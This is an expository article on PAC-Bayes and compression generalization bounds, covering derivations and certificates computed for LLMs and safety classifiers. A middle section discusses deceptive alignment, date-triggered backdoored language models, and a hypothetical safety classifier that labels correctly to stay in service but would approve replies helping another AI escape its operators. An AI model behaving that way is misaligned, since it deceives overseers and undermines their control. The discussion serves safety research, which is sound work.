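# PAC-Bayes and compression bounds as a model for safety guarantees based on a prior

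## What a generalization bound promises and what it assumes

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new examples, given how often it errs on examples that people have already checked. Some of these theorems start from a prior, a set of weights over possible models that an analyst fixes before seeing the data. PAC-Bayes bounds are the best-known family of this kind. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) traces the family to papers of 1997 and 1998 by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester. Compression bounds are closely related and use a prior that favours models describable in few bits. Dziugaite and Roy applied PAC-Bayes to neural networks in 2017, and researchers have since applied it to large language models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation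 Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes bounds for models that screen other models' outputs for safety.

As an example of that last use, suppose a company runs a chatbot and places a second model between the chatbot and its users. The second model reads each prompt together with the chatbot's reply and labels the pair safe or unsafe, and the company blocks the unsafe ones. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, for example, already do this. The company wants to know how often the label will be wrong.

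### The vocabulary

In learning theory, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output, here a pair of texts into a label. A loss assigns a number to each output. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the reference label, so a bound computed with this loss limits how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators. If the annotators all make the same mistake, the classifier can repeat it without raising its measured loss.

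The model's risk is its expected loss on a new pair drawn from a stated distribution, in this case the stream of prompts and replies that the company's users and chatbot produce. With the 0-1 loss, risk is the probability of a wrong label. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has the whole stream, but the company can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample. If annotators check 10,000 pairs and the classifier mislabels 600, the empirical risk is 0.06.

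Inferring risk from empirical risk requires an assumption about the sample, usually that the examples are independent and identically distributed. This means that every checked pair comes from the same distribution as the pairs the classifier will judge in service, and no draw influences another. Ten thousand pairs cut from fifty long conversations would not be independent. Lamb and colleagues point out that the assumption does not restrict what the pairs contain, so the distribution can include jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a chatbot's safety training. Egida, one of the four datasets on which they computed bounds, consists of jailbreak attempts.

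Training could have produced an enormous number of classifiers, and it produced this one because it did well on the sample, so its score there probably overstates how well it will do on new data. The bound accounts for this selection with a prior, which is fixed before anyone sees the sample and spreads a total weight of at most one over all the models that training could have produced. A model with little weight gets a looser bound.

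The bound holds even if the prior is false. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) stresses that an analyst may evaluate the bound with any prior, including one that gives the right answer no weight and that the training procedure never used. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser.

A common way to assign the weights is by description length, the number of bits that a decoder fixed in advance needs to reconstruct the model. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a model with a description of 100 bits, including all overheads, gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even a classifier with billions of parameters can have a short description if the decoder already contains a pretrained model, because then only the adjustments to that model count. Lamb and colleagues use this approach. The pretrained model must be independent of the certification sample, but it may contain any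 amount of information about the subject.

A full PAC-Bayes bound is slightly more general because it applies to a posterior rather than a single model. The posterior is any distribution over models that the analyst picks after seeing the data, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound replaces the prior weight with the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

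### Reading a bound aloud

For a single model h from a countable list of candidates, and with the 0-1 loss, Wilson gives this version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

where R is the risk, r the empirical risk, P(h) the prior weight of the model and n the number of examples. The confidence level is 1 − δ. Take the company's classifier, with 600 errors in 10,000 pairs, and suppose its description takes 100 bits. At 95% confidence the square root comes to about 0.06, and the risk is at most about 0.12. A computed limit of this sort, stated with its confidence level and its distribution, is a certificate.

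If the classifier's description is instead a million bits long and nothing else changes, the square root grows to about 5.9, and the upper bound on the error rate is nearly 600%. Such a bound is vacuous, because we already know without any data that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. To bring the penalty back to 0.06, the company would have to label about 96 million pairs. A bound that isn't vacuous can still be useless in practice. For example, a bound of 0.55 rules out higher error rates, but it is worse than the 0.5 expected from flipping a coin.

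If the company has labels to spare, a simpler option is to set aside 10,000 pairs that it doesn't use in training. If the classifier again gets 600 wrong, the formula without its prior term gives a limit of about 0.072. The prior lets the company train and certify the classifier on the same examples, which Lamb and colleagues want because labelled safety data are often scarce. They also want to learn which properties of a classifier are associated with a tight bound, which a held-out test doesn't show.

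In their experiments on BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 labelled prompt–reply pairs, an ordinary fine-tuning method gave a certificate of 1.000, which is vacuous. A heavily compressed method gave certificates between 0.169 and 0.226 across five classifiers. The lowest means that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the sample, the classifier mislabels at most 16.9% of fresh pairs from the same source.

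The 95% in that sentence refers to how often the procedure gives a valid limit, not to the share of labels that are right. If many companies each drew a sample and ran the procedure, in the long run at most one in twenty would get a limit below the true risk. No company could tell from its own sample whether its limit was too low.

The 16.9% is also an average, so it can conceal poor performance on rare cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two driving models that learn by imitating people. One predicts human steering slightly better than the other on wide, easy roads but does much worse when a rare hazard appears. Because hazards are rare, this model can have the lower average loss even though it is the worse driver. Similarly, a classifier might be nearly perfect on insults but fail on nearly all of the few replies that explain how to make a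 poison, and its risk could still be low.

### Error, shifted error and motive

The guarantee covers only new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the labelled sample. The company might replace the model behind its chatbot or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The classifier would stay the same, but the replies it reads would come from a different distribution, and the old certificate would no longer cover them. Lamb and colleagues treat either change as a shift that requires recomputing the certificate on a newly labelled sample.

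A model operates off distribution when it receives inputs that are absent from the training distribution or far less likely there than in deployment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. A very low error rate on new photographs of fields is consistent with a very high error rate on photographs of beaches.

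Some failures of this sort come from confusion, but in others the model stays competent and pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both with the same agent. In training, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, and it got stuck near the top of the map. In another, with the view unchanged, they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent, its skill intact, followed this bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. The training reward had been correct throughout, but following the expert had earned as much of it as seeking the right order would have.

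Training on a wider range of situations sometimes fixes this. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Longer episodes filled this gap in coverage by including stretches without monsters, and agents trained on those did not develop the habit. Shah and colleagues define "goal" in terms of behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

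A deceptive model behaves well in training because good behaviour there serves an aim that it would pursue differently elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a toy case of two training episodes followed by three deployment episodes. If the agent makes a poor move during training, training replaces its aim with the intended one. Nothing modifies the agent during deployment. An agent that understands this, and wants its own aim served in the last three episodes, does best by behaving as intended in the first two.

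To behave differently later, the model needs a trigger, which is a condition on the input under which its behaviour changes, such as a particular date. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date, and found that in the largest models the bad behaviour often persisted through later safety training. A trigger alone doesn't prove that a model has a motive, since researchers can install a trigger in a model that has no real aims. The experiment does show that a model can behave well on some inputs and still behave badly on others.

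Suppose two classifiers give identical labels on every pair that the company's chatbot and its users currently produce. One labels harmful replies as unsafe because they are harmful. The other gives the same labels because this keeps it in service, and it would approve any future reply that helped another AI system escape its operators' control. The two classifiers have equal error on fresh pairs of the same kind, but their error may differ greatly under new conditions. Neither error measures the classifiers' aims, which explain the labels but do not appear among them, so a deceptive classifier can have a risk of zero even if a well-meaning one has a high risk.

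### Why safety researchers look here

Most evidence about whether a model is safe comes from testing it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, holds that high-assurance alignment will also require formal guarantees. PAC-Bayes is attractive for this purpose because it gives a numerical bound with few assumptions about the model. The prior can be wrong, and the training algorithm can be anything. A companion page, *Learning Theory*, calls for a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the probability that a jailbreak still works.

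Arguments about deceptive models also involve priors, at least in effect. UK AISI starts from the observation that training data determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow range of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. The function that training finds depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some functions over others that come from the architecture, the optimiser and other design choices. In the worst case, these biases lead to a deceptive model. *Scheming AIs* (2023) finds that much of the case for expecting such models rests on a "counting argument", roughly that a great many of the models that would score well in training would do so for ulterior reasons.

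PAC-Bayes bounds and the counting argument both use weights assigned to models before the data come in. A bad choice of weights loosens a PAC-Bayes bound but does not invalidate it. In the counting argument, however, the weights are meant to estimate what training will produce, so a bad estimate gives a wrong conclusion about the danger.

Using a generalization bound as a model for a safety guarantee means replacing "error" with "harmful motive" in the bound's derivation and checking which steps still hold. The derivation needs a loss that someone can score on each example, and an annotator who can mark a label right or wrong cannot identify a motive from a single reply. It also needs the sample to represent later use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each. In a post on its alignment agenda, UK AISI adds that learning theory usually guarantees success in all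 but a small fraction of cases and treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution, whereas in the worst case for safety, the model controls where the failures occur. The weighing of candidates seems more likely to carry over, since it doesn't refer to error.

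## Deriving a guarantee from a prior

The bound for a countable list of models has a short proof. Hoeffding's inequality shows that a single model is unlikely to do much better on the sample than it does in general. A union bound then extends this to every model on the list by adding up the probabilities that the bound fails for each one, with the prior setting each model's share of the total.

### One model, fixed before the data

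Take a classifier h that the company settled on before anyone labelled the sample, and a loss between 0 and 1. Its losses on the n pairs are independent numbers whose mean is the risk R(h), and the empirical risk r(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average falls short of the mean by s or more:

Pr[ R(h) ≥ r(h) + s ] ≤ exp(−2ns²)

Alquier proves this by exponentiating the gap. Independence turns the expectation of the exponential into a product of n factors. Because the loss has a range of 1, each factor is at most exp(t²/8) for any positive t. Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) then bounds the probability that the gap exceeds s by exp(nt²/8 − nts), which is smallest at t = 4s.

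Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the company would add 0.39 percentage points to the observed error rate. The inequality is the only step in the proof that uses the independence of the sample. It also requires a bounded loss, and it limits the result to the distribution that produced the pairs.

The step fails for a classifier that training picked for its high score. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label ten pairs by tossing coins. Each has about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Anyone who picks that classifier and applies Hoeffding's inequality will badly underestimate its risk, which is 50%. Because the choice depended on all ten pairs, the chosen classifier's losses are no longer independent draws.

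### Sharing out the failure probability

The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all the candidates together. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the analyst can treat δ as a budget and give each model the share P(h)δ. Setting exp(−2ns²) equal to that share and solving for s gives each model its own margin. A model with little weight may fail only very rarely, so its margin has to be wide. The shares add up to at most δ because the weights add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every model on the list satisfies the inequality quoted earlier:

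R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

This is often called the Occam bound. Since it covers every model at once, it covers whichever one training returns.

If the list has M models with equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) is ln M. Alquier attributes this term to having to learn which of M predictors is best. Because of the logarithm, the term stays small even for quite long lists. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of binary decision trees. A tree with d yes-or-no questions in a fixed order has 2^d leaves, each with one of two labels, so there are 2^(2^d) such trees. At depth 10 that is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, but its logarithm is only about 710.

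A classifier with a 1,000-bit description has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 693. With 100,000 labelled pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound adds √(696/200,000), or 5.9 percentage points, to the empirical risk.

The result is much better if the classifier makes no errors on the sample. A model whose risk exceeds ε labels n independent pairs correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Giving each model the same share of δ as before leads to

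R(h) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

This bound has no square root, and the same 1,000 bits give a limit of 0.70%. The company would need twice as many pairs to halve this limit, but four times as many to halve the 5.9-point margin.

### From description lengths to weights

The weights 2^(−description length) can serve as a prior only if they add up to at most one. Kraft's inequality guarantees this for a prefix-free code, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If we generate a string of random bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance that it starts with a particular description of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The string can't start with two different descriptions, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other, so these probabilities sum to at most one.

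Ordinary files don't have this property. There are 2^L strings of length L, each with weight 2^(−L), so the weights at each length add up to one and the sum over all lengths is infinite. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) fixes this by counting a file of L bits as L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, which reduces the sum to about 0.82. The 1,000-bit classifier then counts as 1,021 bits, and its margin rises from 5.9 to 6.0 points. If the length is known in advance, as with a fixed number of parameters stored at a fixed precision, the extra bits are unnecessary.

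The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, gives each model h the weight 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that produces h in a given programming language. Nobody can compute K(h) in general, but the length of any such program that produces h is an upper bound on it. As Wilson notes, an analyst can therefore use the size of the actual compressed file in the formula, and the bound remains valid.

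The choice of language has a limited effect, because a program in one language can run in another once a compiler is added. Wilson estimates that such a compiler takes kilobytes at most and calls this negligible beside terabytes of data. But it is significant for small labelled samples. An extra kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, would raise the margin in the company's example from 5.9 points to 17.7.

### Why the prior need not be true

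The proof requires that P's weights add up to at most one and that P doesn't depend on the sample. It doesn't assume that P(h) is the probability that h is correct, or that training returns h with that probability. The bound holds even if training returns the same 1,000-bit classifier every time. A poor prior only widens the margin, as the extra kilobyte did. If P gives the trained model no weight, ln(1/P(h)) is infinite, and the bound still holds but is useless because it allows any risk.

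A wrong prior does more harm in Bayesian inference, where it can produce confident errors. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that the validity of a Bayesian posterior depends on how well both the prior and the likelihood (the assumed probability of the data under each model) match the process that generated the data.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that the zero-error result comes closer than one might have expected to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Shalizi (2010), however, argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the proof relies on there being few short strings, not on their simplicity. Anyone who finds a classifier with a short description has searched a small set, and any other small set fixed in advance would do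 as well.

His deliberately perverse example lists all possible rules in some order and keeps only those at positions m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. The first is at position 16 and the second at about 7.6 trillion. Most of the others are so far down the list that they must be enormously long programs. But for n = 100,000 only 9,592 rules are kept, so giving them equal weights makes ln(1/P(h)) about 9.2. If one of these rules labelled all 100,000 pairs correctly, its risk would be at most 0.012% at 95% confidence, a far lower limit than the 1,000-bit classifier gets. A decoder that already contains the list of kept rules could identify the rule from 14 bits.

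However, none of Shalizi's rules is likely to fit real data, and a tight margin around a 50% error rate isn't useful. The theorem doesn't establish the fact about the world that makes code-length priors useful. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that the solutions machine learning finds on real datasets are often highly compressible. Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to truth, while the bound concerns only prediction, and a model known to be false can predict better than a correct one that is too complicated to fit.

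### From one model to a posterior

The penalty in the Occam bound depends on how many bits it takes to identify one exact model. Often many nearby settings of a network's parameters work equally well, so specifying one of them exactly wastes bits. If parameters can vary continuously, any single setting may also have zero prior weight. PAC-Bayes avoids both problems by bounding the average risk R(Q) of models drawn from a posterior Q. The penalty becomes the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q.

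When Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before. Now suppose that 2⁴⁰⁰ classifiers each have a 1,000-bit description and Q spreads its weight evenly over them. Each has posterior weight 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ and prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the divergence is only 600 bits, or 416 nats.

A union bound can't cover all possible posteriors, because there are uncountably many. The proof instead uses a change of measure due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function f of the model and any posterior Q,

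E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)]

where E_Q and E_P are averages over models drawn from Q and P. To prove it, define a third distribution G that reweights the prior in proportion to exp(f). Writing out the definitions gives KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[exp(f)]. A KL divergence is never negative, and the inequality follows. It lets the analyst control an average under Q, which nobody knows until the data arrive, through an average under P, which everybody knew beforehand.

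Alquier turns this into a bound, originally Catoni's, by choosing f(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)) for some fixed λ > 0.

1. For each model separately, Hoeffding's step limits the expectation of exp(f) over samples to exp(λ²/8n).
2. Averaging over the prior keeps the same limit. Since P doesn't depend on the sample, the two averages can change places, so the expectation over samples of E_P[exp(f)] is also at most exp(λ²/8n).
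3. The change of measure replaces the logarithm of E_P[exp(f)] with the largest value of E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) over all posteriors.
4. Markov's inequality converts the expectation into a statement that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Rearranged, the statement is that for every Q at once

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/8n + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / λ

where r(Q) is the average empirical risk under Q. The posterior that minimises the right-hand side weights each model in proportion to P(h)exp(−λr(h)). This is the Gibbs posterior, and it coincides with the ordinary Bayesian one only for particular choices of loss and λ.

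The certificate applies to the average over Q, so for it to hold as stated, the company would have to draw a new classifier from Q for each pair. Alquier also gives a version for a single draw, in which ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn classifier replaces the KL divergence, and δ limits the probability that the bound fails over both the draw and the sample.

### Three forms and when each is tighter

Most published certificates use one of three formulas. McAllester's looks like the Occam bound:

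R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n )

The Seeger–Maurer form measures the gap between the two risks differently. Let kl(q‖p) be the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, that is, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Then

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

and a computer finds the largest R(Q) that satisfies this. Catoni's later and sharper form has a parameter β > 0, which the analyst must fix in advance:

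R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−βr(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β))

The following limits are for the 1,000-bit classifier with 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.05.

| Empirical risk | McAllester | Seeger–Maurer | Catoni, β = 0.46 | Catoni, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 0.70% | 1.9% | 0.80% |
| 6% | 11.9% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.8% |

McAllester's form follows from the Seeger–Maurer form by Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², so it is never tighter. The gap between the two limits is large when the empirical risk is near zero and almost disappears near one half. At 40%, they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. McAllester's form remains popular because it is explicit and easy to minimise during training, though *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) shows how to compute gradients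 of the Seeger–Maurer limit directly.

Catoni's form can be the tightest of the three, since it lacks the 2√n inside the logarithm, but only if the analyst guesses β well. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues prove that for any one dataset and posterior, Catoni's form with the best β is at least as tight as any other bound from the same general proof. The advantage is greatest on small samples. With 30 examples, an empirical risk of 2%, a divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, Catoni's form with β = 2.24 gives a limit of 16%, while Seeger–Maurer gives 23%. But the best β depends on the data. Foong and colleagues found a case in which, with β fixed beforehand and the empirical risk and divergence allowed to vary, the Seeger–Maurer form was tighter on average than Catoni's with any single β.

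They also compared PAC-Bayes with held-out testing on small artificial classification tasks, using priors and bounds that they had optimised for those tasks. The PAC-Bayes bounds were about as tight as a common approximate test-set bound but looser than the exact one. The exact bound, given in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005), is the highest risk at which a classifier would still have probability δ of making as few test errors as it did.

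### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

Choosing the prior after looking at the certification data invalidates the proof. Suppose a classifier memorises 100,000 labels that were set by coin flips. Its training error is zero and its true risk is 50%. If an analyst then picks a prior with all its weight on this classifier, ln(1/P(h)) is zero and the formula gives a risk limit of 0.003%. With a prior fixed before seeing the data, encoding the labels alone takes about 100,000 bits, and the zero-error formula gives a limit of 69%. That limit is correct but useless, because random guessing has a risk of 50%.

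The prior may depend on data that isn't used to compute the certificate, so an analyst can train it on one part of the labelled set and compute the certificate on the rest. This method gives tight bounds, but García-Pérez and colleagues leave it out of their experiments because on harder tasks it amounts to a more complicated version of an ordinary train–test split. They cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which the posterior barely differed from a prior trained this way.

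Uncounted choices do the same damage but are harder to notice. If the company tries 20 decoders, computes a 95% certificate with each and reports the lowest, the 5% failure probabilities may add up to 100%. The company can account for the choice by splitting δ equally among the 20 decoders, which adds ln 20, about 3 nats, and widens the 5.9-point margin by only about a hundredth of a point. Alquier handles λ in the same way, with a grid of values fixed beforehand. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives a version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ at once, with a small logarithmic penalty.

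Only choices that alter the bound need this treatment. The company can try any number of learning rates, random seeds and stopping points without any such correction, provided that the fixed decoder can describe every resulting classifier, because each of those classifiers already has its share of δ.

However good the prior, the step that uses Hoeffding's inequality fails if the loss is unbounded. For example, if the loss is one million on one input in a million and zero otherwise, the risk is 1, but a sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the bad input and giving an empirical risk of exactly zero. If the loss has a known finite range, the inequality applies, but the margin is multiplied by that range.

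Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) follows earlier work in keeping every probability above a small positive constant. If that constant is one in a million, the loss can't exceed about 13.8, and a margin of 0.059 becomes 0.82 nats. The certificate then covers the model with its adjusted probabilities.

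## Computing a bound for a large language model

The description of a language model stored in the ordinary way is far too long for these formulas to be useful. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and takes up about two billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. With a sample of eight million documents, the Occam bound would be about 930 percentage points above the model's error rate on the sample. Reducing that margin to 10 points would require a description of about 230,000 bits (29 kilobytes), or roughly one bit for every 540 parameters.

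Researchers first got around this problem with image classifiers. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous bound for networks trained on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, by first compressing the networks. In 2022 Lotfi and others tightened the bounds by training only within a small random subspace of the parameters. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to next-token prediction, where a model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

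### From training run to certificate

Computing the bound starts before training, by restricting which models training can produce. The parameters begin at random values generated from a seed. The decoder can regenerate these values, so the compressed model doesn't need to store them. Training can change only the matrices in the attention layers and the last layer, and only by adding the product of two thin matrices to each. For a 768-by-768 matrix and thin matrices of rank 4, this means training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Other researchers had developed this technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for fine-tuning.

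A second restriction makes all the entries of the thin matrices a fixed random projection of one much shorter vector. The decoder can regenerate the projection from a seed too, so the encoder only has to describe the short vector. This can work because a large network has so many good parameter settings that a random slice through the parameter space often passes near one. Lotfi and colleagues call the combination SubLoRA.

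They then train the model from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using gradient descent to update the short vector. Near the end, they round the vector's entries to a small number of levels and keep training so that the model adapts to the rounding. An arithmetic coder then compresses the rounded vector by using fewer bits for common levels. For example, if 90% of the entries are at one level and 10% are at another, each entry takes about 0.47 bits on average instead of one.

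The count must also include every choice the decoder needs, such as the length of the vector, the rank of the thin matrices and the positions of the rounding levels. The researchers also count the learning rate, which the decoder doesn't strictly need but which takes only a few bits.

The loss is cross-entropy, measured here in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To keep it bounded, the researchers mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens:

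p_smoothed = (1 − α) p + α/V

The loss then stays within an interval of width log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the width is 18.8 bits, and the smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but widens the interval, and the margin grows in proportion to its width. Because α counts as part of the description, the analyst can pick the best value after training.

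The last step is to evaluate the formula. Tokens within a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example and average the loss over its tokens. Running a model over the whole corpus would take eight GPUs three days, so they use 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which takes one GPU 45 minutes, and add a second Hoeffding term to account for the subsampling. For an error rate, this term adds about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

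For GPT-2 small, the best upper bound on the loss is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. This means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of at least about 1 in 4,450, compared with 1 in 50,257 for guessing. The best upper bound on top-1 error, the share of tokens that differ from the model's most likely guess, is 96.4%. With LoRA alone, the top-1 bound is vacuous, and with neither restriction, the bound on the loss is 70.76 bits per token.

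These restrictions make the model much worse at predicting text. On held-out text, the certified model's loss is 10.53 bits per token, while an unrestricted GPT-2 small achieves 4.35, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the correct next token. The certified model often writes ungrammatical text. Its certificate is fairly close to its actual, poor performance.

Lotfi and colleagues also certified four larger models, of up to 849 million parameters, and concluded that larger models are more compressible and generalize better. The upper limit on the loss is lower for all four than for GPT-2 small, at between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. But the differences are small and don't follow the order of size, and two of the four have worse top-1 certificates than GPT-2 small. The researchers tuned the larger models less, so the trend might be clearer with better settings.

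### From documents to tokens

OpenWebText contains more than nine billion tokens. If each token counted as an example, a 10-point margin would allow a compressed model of about 260 million bits, or two bits per parameter of GPT-2 small, and ordinary rounding would compress the model enough. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count tokens as examples without assuming that they are independent.

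At each position in the corpus, the proof uses the difference between the model's loss on the actual next token and its expected loss if that token were drawn again from the process that produced the text, with the preceding text held fixed. Given that preceding text, the difference is zero on average. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can move from zero, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The union bound over models then works as before, with n now the number of tokens.

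The price is a different risk on the left-hand side:

(1/m) Σᵢ E[ −log₂ p(Xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ]

Here m is the number of tokens, the lower-case x's are the tokens in the corpus, and only Xᵢ is random. The average therefore runs over contexts already in the data, each with a freshly drawn next token. A model's behavior on contexts outside the corpus does not affect this risk. The document-level risk, by contrast, covers whole new documents from the same source.

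Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative. Many contexts allow a wide range of continuations, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing the ones it saw. They also approximated the risk on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models, using another language model to redraw them, and found that it had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on standard benchmarks. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because there were only four GPT-2 models and they improve steadily with size, so almost any measure that also improves with size would correlate strongly.

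In some applications, people care about the fixed contexts themselves. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, start from known sequences and look for promising mutations. The same paper certifies small models of antibody sequences for this purpose.

With so many examples available, the researchers could certify models that other people had trained in the usual way. They rounded the weights to a few bits each, compressed the file with gzip and used the compressed size in the formula. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they used published two-bit versions and measured the loss on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They didn't know which texts Meta had trained on, but didn't need to, because the description length covered the whole model.

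| Model | One example is | Loss certificate, bits per token | Top-1 error certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | a document | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | a token | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | a token | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large, rounded after training | a token | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, two-bit | a token | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, two-bit | a token | 6.39 | 58.3% |

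Uniform guessing costs 15.62 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 with LLaMA's.

For comparison, the researchers computed the same kind of certificate for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the previous few. The best result was 10.5 bits, for a table that looks back one token. Tables that look back further do worse because they have too many entries to store. The token-level certificate for the SubLoRA model is no better than 10.5 bits, but the one for the rounded GPT-2 small is much better.

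The certificates also get worse as the models get larger. At two bits per parameter, describing the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 points to the bound on its top-1 error. The 7-billion-parameter model's description adds only about 6. The larger model predicts the text better, but not by enough to make up the difference.

### Why the penalty can shrink with scale

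That comparison holds the data fixed while the model grows. In practice, developers increase both. For a given computing budget, the lowest loss comes from about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as compute-optimal or Chinchilla scaling. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* derives a bound for models trained at this ratio. Let C be the description length per training token, in nats. The certified loss exceeds the training loss by at most

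C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding)

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Azuma's inequality uses only the worst-case range of the loss, which gives a margin proportional to √C. The new bound takes the observed variation into account, so its largest term is proportional to C, which is smaller when C is well below one.

With three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the paper's round figures add a margin of about 1.8 nats per token (one nat is 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2. The bound becomes vacuous at 11 nats. With Azuma's inequality and α = 0.1, the same description length would give a margin of about 3 nats.

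As a model grows along this path, its predictions become more consistent, so Σ falls. Rounding its parameters to a fixed number of bits also degrades it less, at least in the Pythia models, a public family with available training data and intermediate checkpoints. But at four bits per parameter, C is the same for every model size, and so are the two terms that make up most of the margin. These terms can shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

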